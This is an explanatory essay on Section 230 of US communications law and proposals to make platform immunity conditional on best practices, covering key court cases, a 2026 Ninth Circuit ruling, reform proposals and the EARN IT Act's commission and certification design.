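# Section 230 as a conditional safe harbor: immunity in return for best practices, and what it would require of AI firms

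## What does Section 230 protect, and what would a conditional version change?

Section 230, a provision of United States communications law that Congress passed in 1996, shields websites, apps and other online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. If a user libels someone on a message board, the victim can sue the user but generally not the company that runs the board, however carelessly the company runs it. Some legislators would let a service keep its immunity only while it met a written standard of conduct. A rule that protects a firm from specified legal claims if it meets stated conditions is called a safe harbor, and the protection it gives is called conditional immunity. Since 2025 legislators have drafted similar safe harbors for companies that develop AI systems.

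Whether a firm would want immunity in return for following best practices depends on how much protection it already has without meeting any conditions, and on fine distinctions between kinds of legal protection that sound alike.

### The problem in 1996

American defamation law had long treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper that prints a libel is liable as if it had written the libel itself. A bookstore or newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that something it carried was defamatory. In the early 1990s courts had to decide which of these an online service resembled, and their answers were hard to reconcile.

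An outside firm uploaded a newsletter called Rumorville to CompuServe, an early online service, where subscribers could read it immediately. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc*, Judge Leisure (1991) likened CompuServe to a newsstand because it had no more control over the newsletter than a library has over its books. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that CompuServe knew or should have known about the libel, and they had no evidence of either, according to the Internet Library, a digest of internet cases.

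Prodigy, a competitor, moderated its message boards with screening software and "Board Leaders" who deleted messages that broke its guidelines. The firm Stratton Oakmont sued over anonymous posts, and in 1995 a New York trial court decided that this moderation made Prodigy a publisher. The court reasoned that Prodigy's "conscious choice" to exercise editorial control had exposed it to greater liability (Brannon and Holmes, 2024, *Section 230*, Congressional Research Service). Under that ruling, a service that reviewed nothing was safer from liability than one that moderated its boards. Representative Christopher Cox called the ruling "backward", and he and Representative Ron Wyden wrote the amendment that became Section 230. The conference report on the final bill named the Prodigy decision as one that Congress meant to overrule.

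### What the statute says, and what courts made of it

In the United States Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* (2020), subsection (c)(1) forbids treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, so a service has no protection for material that it helped to create. Whether a chatbot's answer counts as someone else's information is contested. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service from liability for taking down, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable, or for giving others the tools to filter such material.

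Section 230 requires good faith only for takedowns under (c)(2). Subsection (c)(1) has no such requirement, and as Brannon and Holmes point out, courts have applied it to removals too, so a defendant can often avoid the question of good faith. In 1998 Congress added the statute's one positive duty, which is to tell new customers that parental controls are commercially available, but nothing in the text makes immunity depend on it.

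Under subsection (e), Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, intellectual property claims, claims under communications privacy law, or the enforcement of state laws consistent with it. In 2018 Congress added certain sex-trafficking claims and prosecutions to these exceptions. Each exception is a carve-out, meaning that it removes immunity for one kind of claim regardless of how much care the firm took.

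The text leaves open whether a service is liable if it knows about a harmful post and does too little. The first federal appeals court to interpret (c)(1) faced that question in 1997. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone had anonymously posted an ad on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. Buyers were told to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ad. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly, but more posts appeared, and within a week he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for negligence, arguing that Congress had ruled out only publisher liability and left the newsstand rule in place, so AOL had to act once he reported the hoax.

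Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected this in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). He reasoned that defamation law treats a distributor as one type of publisher, so the statute covers both. He also thought liability on notice would work badly online. Every complaint would require an investigation and a legal judgment about the post, and since a service risked liability only for leaving material up, it would delete whatever anyone complained about. A service that screened its own boards would learn of more bad posts and therefore face more suits, which was the same problem as in the Prodigy case. AOL won on the pleadings, meaning that Zeran lost even though the court assumed his factual allegations were true, so it did not matter whether AOL had been slow to act.

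Other federal appeals courts largely followed *Zeran*. Justice Clarence Thomas has since questioned whether Section 230 really displaces distributor liability, and the court that decided *Zeran* gave "publisher" a narrower reading in 2022. But the central result still holds, as a recent trafficking case shows. In the Ninth Circuit's *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), an unpublished decision of November 3, the plaintiff alleged that Meta had failed to take "reasonable steps" against sex traffickers on Instagram. The judges held that Section 230 barred the trafficking claim, without asking what steps Meta had taken. (The 2018 exception covers a civil trafficking claim only if the underlying conduct violates the criminal trafficking statute.)

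The immunity has limits because some claims do not treat the service as the publisher of someone else's content. Brannon and Holmes describe a 2021 case in which the plaintiffs blamed Snapchat's "speed filter" for encouraging reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the suit go ahead because Snap could have fixed the alleged defect without changing anything its users posted. Plaintiffs use this argument in much of the current litigation against social media companies.

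### Keep, repeal, carve out or condition

Congress could leave Section 230 as it is, and so far it mostly has. But the Senate Commerce Committee was still hearing testimony in March 2026 on whether and how to change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026).

Repeal has support in both parties. A 2026 resolution in the California Assembly urged Congress to adopt a bipartisan proposal that would end Section 230 over two years, partly to get large technology companies to negotiate a narrower reform. Repeal would bring back the uncertainty of the early 1990s about when services are liable for what their users say, but it would not make them liable for all of it. A plaintiff would still need a valid legal claim, and the First Amendment would still defeat some claims, though Brannon and Holmes judge that it likely protects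 services less than Section 230 does.

A carve-out is more targeted. Congress removes immunity for claims about a particular harm, as it did with trafficking. Careful and careless firms lose the same protection, although taking care may still help a firm win under ordinary negligence law.

A condition, by contrast, lets every firm that meets the standard keep its immunity. Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* describes one example, the Intimate Privacy Protection Act, which Representative Jake Auchincloss introduced in 2024. It would have imposed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. Services would have needed a "reasonable" process for dealing with cyberstalking, privacy violations and digital forgeries, including removal within 24 hours and a clear way to report abuse. A service that failed to meet the duty would have lost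 its (c)(1) immunity but kept its (c)(2) protection for good-faith takedowns.

In practice, bills mix these approaches. The STOP CSAM Act of 2025 would carve out claims that a platform knowingly or recklessly hosted child sexual abuse material, but it adds a small condition by offering a defense to platforms that remove the material within 48 hours of learning about it.

### What a firm gets for complying

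"Immunity" is a loose word, and a bill that promises it could be promising any of several things.

The strongest protection is immunity from suit, a right not to be tried at all. Next is a defense to liability, under which the firm wins if the defense applies but has no right to avoid the litigation that decides whether it does. An affirmative defense is a type of defense to liability that the defendant must raise and prove, and it defeats the claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. A rebuttable presumption is weaker still. The court presumes, for example, that the firm took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. A cap on damages limits how much the firm pays if the plaintiff wins.

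These categories overlap a little. AOL pleaded Section 230 as an affirmative defense in *Zeran* and still won before either side presented evidence, because the plaintiff's own complaint showed that a stranger had written the posts.

| Form of protection | Who has to prove what | Earliest stage at which it can end the case | If the judge refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity from suit | The firm shows that it qualifies | Motion to dismiss | The firm can usually appeal at once |
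| Defense to liability | Depends on the statute; sometimes the complaint settles it | Motion to dismiss | The case continues, and the firm appeals after final judgment |
| Affirmative defense | The firm proves every element | Usually summary judgment, after discovery | Same |
| Rebuttable presumption | The firm proves the fact that triggers it; the plaintiff then disproves the presumed conclusion | Usually summary judgment | The case goes to trial without it |
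| Cap on damages | The firm shows that it qualifies | None; it applies to the award | The firm owes the full award |

In a hypothetical case, a woman's former partner posts her home address on a social network and invites strangers to visit. She reports the posts three times, the company takes nine days to remove them, and she sues it for negligence.

Under current law, the company files a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true. Because another person wrote the posts and the claim faults the company for leaving them up, the judge dismisses the case without considering the nine days.

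Now suppose that immunity requires a reasonable process for handling reports of stalking. The complaint alleges that the company ignored three reports. The judge must still assume that this is true, in which case the company may well have failed the condition. So the motion to dismiss fails and discovery begins. Her lawyers demand the company's logs of reports, its staffing records and its internal messages, and question its head of safety under oath. After that the company can ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants only if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. There is often a real dispute about whether a process was "reasonable", and then the case goes to trial.

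What happens next depends on the form of protection. If the company has immunity from suit, it may be able to appeal the judge's refusal immediately and end the case there. If it has an affirmative defense, it must persuade the jury that its process met the standard, so any gap in its records hurts the company. With a rebuttable presumption, the same gap hurts the woman, because once the company has shown whatever fact triggers the presumption, she has to prove that it was careless. On this point, the supposedly weaker protection is better for the company than an affirmative defense. With a cap, she can win outright, but the judge cuts the award down to the limit.

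A drafter can avoid some of this by choosing a condition that a judge can check from a document, such as a valid certificate on a public register. The case could then end at the motion to dismiss again. The drawback is that immunity would depend on the certificate rather than the company's actual conduct.

Early dismissal saves a company a lot of money, especially in weak cases. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a plaintiff seeks $1 million and has a 5 percent chance of winning it, that a defense through trial costs $500,000, and that a successful motion to dismiss costs $50,000. With no protection, the company expects to lose $50,000 in damages and $500,000 in legal fees. Protection that ends the case on a motion to dismiss saves it $500,000 of that total, while protection that works only at trial saves it $50,000. Most of the savings come from avoiding legal fees, and a company that has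 to pay them even with protection has good reason to settle, or to delete the user's post before anyone sues.

Section 230 cases have normally ended early. Brannon and Holmes cite a study by the legal scholar David Ardia, which found that almost all unreversed federal decisions on the defense up to September 2009 came on motions to dismiss or for summary judgment.

### The August 2026 ruling

On August 10, 2026, the appeals court decided which kind of protection Section 230 itself provides. The case came out of thousands of lawsuits in which individuals, school districts and states allege, among other things, that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior in young users. The trial judge found that Section 230 barred some claims but let others go on. Meta appealed without waiting for a trial, which a party can do only in a few situations. It relied on the collateral order doctrine,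 which allows an early appeal if the order conclusively settles an important issue separate from the merits, and an appeal after final judgment would come too late to protect the right at stake.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. Because an appeal after judgment would be soon enough, the panel dismissed Meta's appeal. She wrote that a statutory right to avoid trial normally has to be explicit, and that Congress knows how to create one. Her examples include an antitrust statute that expressly frees certain defendants from the burden of discovery and trial, and the PREP Act, which makes those it covers "immune from suit and liability".

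Meta's best textual argument rested on a sentence in subsection (e)(3): "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. Meta argued that because the second half already covers liability, the first half should add something, namely freedom from suit. Nguyen read the sentence as a preemption clause, one that displaces conflicting state law. She suggested that "cause of action" might cover suits for injunctions, or that Congress may just have been thorough. She also noted that the House version lacked the sentence and that the conference report called the changes to that version minor, which would be an odd way to describe a new right not to be sued. Earlier Ninth Circuit opinions had sometimes called Section 230 an immunity from suit, but none had decided whether a defendant could appeal early. The only appeals court that had decided that question,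 the Tenth Circuit in 2016, had reached the same conclusion as Nguyen.

Critics say that the panel gave away the most useful part of the law. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick recalled the same court's warning in *Roommates.com* (2008) that websites could face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" if they had to fight every close case. Roommates.com lost its immunity for one feature, litigated for four more years, and won anyway. Masnick also cited Jeff Kosseff, a historian of the statute, who reads the drafting record the opposite way and says the conferees added the sentence in (e)(3) to block litigation. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), stressed that small services cannot afford years of litigation and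 would remove lawful speech to stay out of court. The EFF post faults the panel for not discussing the *Roommates.com* ruling, in which the full court said that Section 230 protects websites from costly legal battles as well as from ultimate liability. Nguyen did cite that ruling several times, but never that passage.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which filed a brief in the case, defends the ordinary rule that a party gets one appeal, at the end of the case. Without that rule, parties could prolong litigation and raise its cost by appealing each decision separately.

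The critics have a fair point that the panel's reading leaves (e)(3) with little effect. Their argument from precedent is weaker, because Techdirt concedes that no other court had squarely held such refusals to be immediately appealable. Masnick's headline also overstates the damage, since a judge can still dismiss a claim at the outset under Section 230. Three months after the ruling, the November decision in the Instagram case upheld such a dismissal of the trafficking claim, although it reversed the trial judge on another part of the suit. A trial judge can also permit an early appeal, although the judge in the Meta litigation had refused to do so for an earlier set of claims. The ruling hurts a company when the trial judge wrongly rejects its defense, or is unsure and lets the case proceed. Meta was in that position in August. The court refused to delay the first trial, and according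 to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026), jury selection was due to start in Oakland two days later.

This is a bigger problem for a conditional scheme than for the current Section 230. Today most defendants can show from the complaint itself that someone else wrote the post. If immunity depends on the defendant's conduct, the facts will more often be in real dispute, and judges will more often refuse to dismiss. After this ruling, each refusal means discovery and perhaps a trial before any appeal as of right. A firm could spend heavily on compliance, satisfy every condition, and still pay for most of the lawsuit it expected to avoid.

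The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also makes it hard to argue that a conditional scheme implicitly confers immunity from suit. Nguyen drew on a Supreme Court decision from earlier in 2026 that distinguishes true immunity, which a party can claim without saying it followed the law, from a merits defense, which gives a reason why the party did nothing wrong. A firm that says it met the standard of care is raising a merits defense.

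Congress could get around this by expressly writing immunity from suit into the bill, as it did in the PREP Act, or by adding a right to appeal early. Either would give complying firms a protection that Section 230 does not give them now, and so a reason to accept conditions. But if the condition depends on how a firm behaved, someone still has to investigate that, which will cost money however the statute is worded.

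## Why condition the immunity, and on what standard of conduct?

Supporters of conditional immunity know it would make some lawsuits longer and more expensive, but they think this is worthwhile because Section 230 protects a service that ignores victims as much as one that helps them. Danielle Citron's *How to Fix Section 230* (2023) gives the example of Matthew Herrick, who sued the dating app Grindr. By his account, someone was impersonating him on the app and posting nude images of him. Grindr received more than 100 emails about this and refused even to block the impersonator's IP address. The court dismissed the suit, so Grindr never had to explain its response.

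Citron is a law professor at the University of Virginia and works with victims through the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative. Her economic argument is that sites earn advertising money from abuse while the victims bear the harm, often losing jobs and friendships. A site that bears none of the harm has little reason to prevent it. The worst sites invite the abuse. One of her examples, the Candid Forum, boasted on its front page that phone cameras had made "upskirt" photos easier to take.

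A column in Above the Law, a legal news site, answered Citron that the largest platforms already ban this kind of material. It argued that they enforce the bans badly because nobody can moderate perfectly, not because Section 230 lets them ignore the problem. That may well be true of Facebook, but it is no defense of the Candid Forum. The difficulty of moderating perfectly is also a reason to judge services by their efforts instead of their results, as most of the conditional proposals try to do.

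Repeal would let victims sue both kinds of site, but it would also change how careful services behave. The Justice Department's June 2020 review, *Section 230 — Nurturing Innovation or Fostering Unaccountability?*, gives the example of a customer who writes that a restaurant's soup was cold. The review site can't tell whether it was, so without immunity it would probably delete any review that a restaurant complained about. The department decided against repeal at that time. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, adds in *Proposals to Reform Section 230* (2021) that large companies could adapt to repeal but many small ones could not.

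Carve-outs have a similar problem, as the 2018 exception for sex trafficking showed. Craigslist closed its personals section, saying it could not risk its other services. According to Citron, other companies removed lawful sexual material, and sex workers lost sites where they shared safety tips. Federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal provision in only two cases, and some of the trade had moved to sites overseas.

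The carve-out offered Craigslist no immunity for moderating well, so closing its personals section was the safe choice. Craigslist might have kept the section open if taking certain precautions would have preserved its immunity. But a condition like that works only if a company can tell in advance which precautions are enough.

### Reasonable steps, or a list of duties

In 2017 Citron and Benjamin Wittes, a founder of Lawfare, proposed limiting (c)(1) to a service that "takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of its services". Unlawful uses meant anything that broke criminal or civil law, so the condition would have applied to every kind of claim, including defamation. They did not specify the reasonable steps, which juries would have determined case by case with help from expert witnesses.

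An open standard like this can cover kinds of abuse that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law. But a company learns whether it did enough only from a jury's verdict, and the next jury may disagree. Citron now says that she and Wittes did not grapple with this uncertainty. She had learned from the trafficking exception that companies respond to vague rules by deleting too much. She also feared that, after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, platforms would take down information about reproductive health as a precaution.

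Her 2023 proposal is therefore much narrower. The condition would apply only to claims involving cyberstalking, cyber harassment or "intimate privacy violations", such as taking, faking or sharing intimate images without consent. In those cases the platform would have to prove that it took reasonable steps, which Congress would define as six duties:

- give people a way to report the abuse;
- have a process for dealing with reports;
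- try to prevent the abuse from recurring;
- keep basic logs, so that victims can identify and sue their abusers;
- remove intimate images that were posted without the subject's consent;
- remove material that a court has found unlawful.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or another expert agency could fill in the details and update them. Citron would also make sites that deliberately solicit or keep up this kind of abuse ineligible for immunity.

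The list settles some questions easily, such as whether a site has a reporting form. But "try to prevent the abuse from recurring" is hardly more definite than "reasonable steps", although industry practice helps define it. Meta, TikTok and Bumble, for example, share a database of digital fingerprints of known intimate images, which helps each of them block copies. A court could ask whether a similar company used a similar tool. The opposite danger is that a company does exactly what is on the list and ignores a new form of abuse until the agency updates it.

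Even with a list, Citron expects discovery and often a jury trial. In a footnote, she suggests a cheaper procedure in which a judge would decide early, after limited discovery, whether the platform had met its duties. Judges already do something like this when a defendant contests the court's jurisdiction over it. She isn't sure that the constitutional right to a civil jury trial would allow the procedure she suggests. If it did, a complying firm could avoid much of the expense it would otherwise face under the Ninth Circuit's August ruling.

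### Letting an outside body write the standard

*A Path Forward for Section 230 Reform* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2021) proposes that platforms owe a duty of care. A standard-setting organization authorized by the FTC or another agency would write guidelines for each industry, and a platform could have its moderation practices certified under them. If sued, the platform would file those practices as a "certified answer". A judge could check this document early, and it would usually end the case at that stage.

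To proceed with her suit, the plaintiff would have to show that the platform did not follow its certified practices, that it should have known about the harm, and that it failed to prevent or fix it. She would also have to state her facts in more detail than usual at the outset. These requirements amount to a rebuttable presumption that the platform acted reasonably, applied much earlier in the case than most such presumptions. Some plaintiffs with good cases would struggle to meet them. Herrick, for example, knew how many complaints Grindr had received, but without discovery he could not know what Grindr's staff did with them.

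The center would leave most defamation claims barred, except where the platform knew, or should have known, that a post was defamatory. This exception is big because it would bring back the newsstand rule that the court rejected in *Zeran*.

ITIF proposes two changes and argues that neither would work without the other. Congress would first limit (c)(1) to services "acting in good faith", leaving courts to define the term. On its own, this would make nuisance suits harder to dismiss, because a service would have to prove its good faith. So Congress would also create a voluntary safe harbor. A service that followed "standard industry measures", and gave the Commerce Department an outside audit to prove it, would have limited financial liability. ITIF thinks a safe harbor alone would raise costs and give regulators too much control over speech. With both changes, legitimate services could protect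 themselves from nuisance suits, and courts could deal with the bad actors.

The Commerce Department would check only that the measures came from an open process that involved enough companies, civil society groups and government bodies. It could not approve or reject the measures. ITIF wanted to stop any administration from using the standard to ban end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the service from reading its users' messages. Critics had feared such a ban under the EARN IT Act, a 2020 bill that tied immunity to best practices against child exploitation.

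ITIF's idea of good faith is stricter than the term suggests, because it would exclude services that negligently let illegal material spread. Negligence means a lack of reasonable care, so a service that skipped the safe harbor would face something close to the open standard that Citron and Wittes proposed.

Facebook's chief executive also supported conditional immunity. In *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg (2021) told a House hearing that platforms should have to show that they have "adequate systems" for finding and removing certain types of unlawful content. He suggested that a third party could define "adequate", with lower demands on smaller platforms, and said the definition should exclude unrelated issues such as encryption. Under his proposal, a platform would not be liable just because one item escaped detection.

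Zuckerberg did not say which content he meant or who the third party would be. Reason, a libertarian magazine, said that his qualifiers needed "considerable elaboration". Engadget's *No one agrees on how to fix Big Tech* (2021) pointed out that Facebook already had a system of this kind. In the same testimony, Zuckerberg said that the company had more than 35,000 people working on safety and security. His condition would have added little to Facebook's costs but might have been expensive for a new competitor.

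### The same bargain for other purposes

The Justice Department's 2020 proposals rely mainly on carve-outs. They would remove immunity for claims about child sexual abuse, terrorism and cyberstalking, and for platforms that purposely facilitate federal crimes. But the June review also recommended making immunity conditional on a service giving users an easy way to flag unlawful content. The department reasoned that a platform could otherwise avoid learning about such content by making it hard to report.

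The U.S. Department of Justice put these ideas into draft legislation that September. Under the draft, a platform could also lose its immunity over a single item if it knew the item was on its service and broke federal criminal law, but failed to remove it, report it where the law requires, or preserve the evidence.

Another part of the draft would have protected takedowns only if the service followed its published rules, treated similar posts alike, and usually gave the user an explanation and a chance to respond. The department wanted platforms to remove more criminal material but to be more restrained about removing anything else.

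Senator Josh Hawley's *Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act* (2019) would have made large companies' immunity depend only on restraint in moderation. To get a certificate from the FTC, a company would have had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it did not moderate in a politically biased way. Without one, it would have lost its immunity under both (c)(1) and (c)(2). The bill applied to companies with more than 30 million monthly users in the United States, 300 million worldwide, or $500 million in annual revenue. Certificates would have lasted two years, and granting one would have required a majority of the commissioners plus one, or four of the five. Hawley's office described the proof as an external audit, but the bill does not provide for an outside auditor.

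Suppose a social network deletes false claims about how to vote, and most of the people posting them support the same party. Hawley's bill would have treated a disproportionate effect on one party as bias, even if unintended. The network could have defended the deletions as a business necessity, but only if no policy with a less lopsided effect was available. Deleting the posts might therefore count as responsible moderation under a safety standard and still put the network's immunity certificate at risk. Berin Szóka, the president of the think tank TechFreedom, complained in *Hawley Proposes a Fairness Doctrine for the Internet* that online services would in effect need a government license. According to ProPublica's *S.1914*, the bill's last major action was its introduction.

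Lawmakers could condition immunity on things other than safety. ITIF lists other bills that would have made immunity depend on giving up ranked news feeds or targeted advertising. At a Senate hearing for the statute's thirtieth anniversary, the witness Nadine Farid Johnson said that any change should tie protection to standards such as privacy and transparency, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*. Whoever controls the standard for immunity can use it to get things other than safety from the companies.

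### Testing the designs on one image

Suppose users post 100,000 unlawful intimate images on a large service, and the service removes 99,000 of them. A woman sues over one of the 1,000 that remain. In most of these designs, her case depends heavily on whether the service knew about her image.

| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Claims it affects | If the service never knew of the image | If she reported it and it stayed up |
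|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citron and Wittes, 2017 | Juries, case by case | All claims over unlawful uses | Probably protected, perhaps only after a trial | A jury decides whether the service's efforts were reasonable |
| Citron, 2023 | Congress, with updates from an agency | Intimate privacy, stalking, harassment | Probably protected, after discovery | Probably not protected |
| International Center for Law & Economics | A standards body authorized by an agency | Illegal or harmful conduct, and some defamation | Usually protected early in the case | Probably not protected |
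| ITIF | A broad industry-led group | All claims that (c)(1) now blocks | Limited financial liability, if it passed its audit | The same, but a court could order removal if it found bad faith |
| Zuckerberg | An unnamed third party | "Certain types of unlawful content" | Protected, if its systems are adequate | He did not say |
| U.S. Department of Justice | Congress | Mainly claims tied to federal crimes | Protected, unless a carve-out applies | Not protected, if the image breaks federal criminal law |
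| Hawley, 2019 | Congress, with the FTC judging compliance | All claims, for large companies | Depends on its political neutrality | Depends on its political neutrality |

Some of these answers are guesses, because the proposals are unclear on this point. Citron says that a platform can keep its immunity even if its efforts fail in a particular case. But her fifth duty, to remove intimate images posted without consent, has no exception for images the platform missed, so read literally, it would make even one leftover image a violation. She compares the duty to copyright law's notice and takedown, so she probably means it to begin when someone reports the image, but a bill would have to specify that.

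The International Center for Law & Economics leaves a similar gap. It says that a platform never acts reasonably when it leaves up material it knows is illegal, but also that a plaintiff must show that the platform departed from its certified practices. If those practices allowed a week to review a report, and the reported image spread on the second day, it is unclear who would win.

The 99 percent figure would be of limited help to the service, because calculating it requires knowing how many unlawful images there were, including those that nobody found. Companies usually publish a different figure. Zuckerberg testified that Facebook had removed about 12 million pieces of hate speech from its groups in a year and had found 87 percent of them proactively. That is a share of what Facebook removed, so it doesn't show how much Facebook missed. A removal rate also doesn't measure speed, since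 an image removed after a month counts the same as one removed in a minute.

A sensible law would treat the two versions of the woman's case differently. If nobody told the service about her image, its liability should depend on whether its system was good enough, and a 99 percent success rate would be strong evidence that it was. If she reported the image and the service left it up, its success with the other 99,000 should not matter. Congress could make immunity conditional on the quality of the system and add a separate rule for reported items. The Justice Department suggested something close to this in its review, saying that a carve-out for bad actors could back up a scheme for earning immunity.

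### Deleting too much, and favoring the biggest

Under a rule for reported items, services might delete whatever anyone complains about, which was the worry in *Zeran*. The Justice Department addressed this by applying its rule only to federal crimes and leaving the immunity for defamation intact. A platform can often recognize child sexual abuse material on sight, but it usually can't tell whether a damaging claim about someone is true.

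Citron accepts that some people would use false reports to silence others, but she thinks the risk is worth taking because abuse silences people too. She cites Jonathon Penney's survey of 1,296 American adults, in which 87 percent said that a new law with tough penalties for online harassment would either make them more likely to speak online or make no difference. Women were more likely than men to say that they would take part more. But the 87 percent combines people who expected to speak more with people who expected no change, and both groups were predicting their own behavior. It also doesn't account for the lawful posts that a worried platform would remove. Later experiments by Citron, Penney and Alexis Shore did ask about measures taken by platforms. In the preliminary results, participants said that such protection would make them more willing to share intimate things.

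The other common objection is that conditions favor large companies, which already have moderators and lawyers. The digital rights group Fight for the Future opposed limiting Section 230 because doing so "could devastate" smaller platforms, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in ETCentric's *Congress Grills Big Tech Executives on Accountability Issues*. Citron calls the objection fair but replies that a small site can do enormous damage. Her example is Anon-IB, which probably has few employees but has tormented thousands of women and girls.

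Exempting small companies would therefore protect many of the worst sites. ITIF adds that the exemption would push growing companies to sell to a larger rival before they crossed the threshold. Zuckerberg proposed demanding less of smaller platforms, while ITIF proposed making the safe harbor optional, so that a start-up could wait to join until it had a working business.

These replies address the cost of complying better than the cost of proving compliance. A company with five employees might meet a modest standard with a reporting form and a few hours of work a week. But if a plaintiff disputes that this was reasonable, the company still has to pay for discovery, and those legal fees don't shrink in proportion to its size. So the small-firm objection is strongest against the open standard of 2017, and weaker against a scheme in which a certificate can end the case early, provided a small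 firm can afford the certificate.

### Where the sunset bills stand

Some legislators would rather set a date for Section 230 to expire and negotiate the replacement afterward. In 2020, the Justice Department's review mentioned a sunset as a way to make future legislators reconsider the immunity as technology changed. The bipartisan plan that the California resolution endorsed would give Congress two years. The much broader TRUMP AMERICA AI Act proposal also includes a sunset.

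None of these had become law by late 2026. In November some senators still hoped to pass online safety measures in the annual defense policy bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*), though such measures need not change Section 230. Any sunset bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

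## How would the EARN IT Act have made platforms earn immunity?

The Eliminating Abusive and Rampant Neglect of Interactive Technologies Act, or EARN IT Act, was the most detailed attempt in Congress to make Section 230 immunity conditional. Lindsey Graham, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in March 2020 with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and eleven other senators. It dealt with one harm, the sexual exploitation of children online, including images and videos the bill calls child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In a statement reproduced by IssueVoter, Blumenthal called the platforms' immunity a privilege and said "they have to earn it".

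Four months later, the committee removed the provisions that would have made platforms earn immunity. The official print, U.S. Congress' *EARN IT Act of 2020* (2020), shows the March version as struck-out text with its replacement underneath.

### Nineteen people and eleven topics

A new 19-member commission, chaired by the Attorney General, would have recommended the best practices. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the chair of the FTC would also have had seats. The top Democrat and top Republican in each chamber of Congress would each have appointed four of the other 16 members. Four of those appointees had to be investigators or prosecutors of online child exploitation, and four had to be survivors or people who help victims. Another four had to work for online services, two at services with at least 30 million monthly users in the United States and two at services with fewer than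 10 million. The last four had to be two experts in constitutional law, consumer protection or privacy, and two computer scientists or engineers.

The commission could recommend a practice only if 14 members supported it, so any six could block one. The Attorney General, the Homeland Security secretary, the investigators and the prosecutors had six seats among them, enough to block a practice but eight short of the number needed to pass one. The company employees and the computer scientists also had six. The EFF, which opposed the bill, overstated when it called the commission "dominated by law enforcement".

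The commission had 18 months to write the practices, counted from the day the leaders had filled most of their seats. The practices had to address eleven matters:

- preventing, identifying, disrupting and reporting child sexual exploitation;
- working with nonprofits and other services to preserve, remove and report it;
- retaining the material, along with data on the users' identity and location;
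- receiving and sorting reports from users;
- rating the type and severity of the material on a standard scale;
- training and supporting the moderators who review it;
- publishing transparency reports;
- coordinating with voluntary industry programs;
- age ratings and age gates;
- parental controls;
- making contractors and affiliates follow the practices too.

The bill lists these topics without setting standards for them. An age gate, for example, can be a box where the user types a birth date, or it can be a check of government identification, and the two differ greatly in cost and effect on privacy. A company reading the bill in March 2020 couldn't have known which it would need.

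The bill also required the commission to offer alternatives suited to a service's size, product and business model, and let it leave out topics that made no sense for a particular kind of service. A company that only stores data for other companies, for example, might not have needed parental controls. The members had to consider cost, competition, privacy, data security and the effect on police investigations when writing the practices. They had to update the practices at least every five years.

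### From a recommendation to a law

The Attorney General then had 30 days to approve or deny the practices, "upon agreement with" the Homeland Security secretary and the FTC chair. The text has no provision for disagreement among the three. The Attorney General had to give public written reasons for a denial, and the commission could submit a new version.

Once the practices were approved, congressional leaders would have had to introduce a bill containing only those practices. Committees would have had 45 days to consider it. The full chambers could have taken it up after 60 days, with at most ten hours of debate, and senators could not have amended or filibustered it.

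In *The EARN IT Act Threatens Our Online Freedoms*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Riana Pfefferkorn (2020) objected that the bill gave an unelected commission's recommendations the force of law. This objection is only partly fair to the March text, because both chambers had to vote for the practices before anyone could certify compliance with them. But Congress would have had to accept or reject the practices as a whole, and the Attorney General could have kept them from reaching Congress.

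### What the officer would have signed

The bill would have let an officer of a company file a written certification with the Attorney General within a year of the practices becoming law, and every year after that. The officer had to state that the company had thoroughly reviewed how it was carrying out the practices, and that it had a reasonable basis to conclude that the review showed no "material non-compliance". The company did not need an outside check of its work before filing. The Justice Department would have published a list on its website of the companies that filed.

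If the Attorney General had reason to believe a certification was false, he could have issued a civil investigative demand. This is like a subpoena, but the government can use it before filing a lawsuit. The company would have had to hand over documents, answer written questions or give testimony. This procedure came from the federal law on false claims for government money. An officer who knowingly filed a false certification would have faced a fine, up to two years in prison, or both.

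Officers would have risked prison for lying, not for their company's poor performance. If the practices had required a company to review user reports within a day, and its own audit found that it missed the deadline for 2 percent of them, an officer who thought this immaterial could probably have signed. An officer who signed after an audit found that the company missed the deadline for 40 percent, or who signed without ordering a review, would have risked prosecution.

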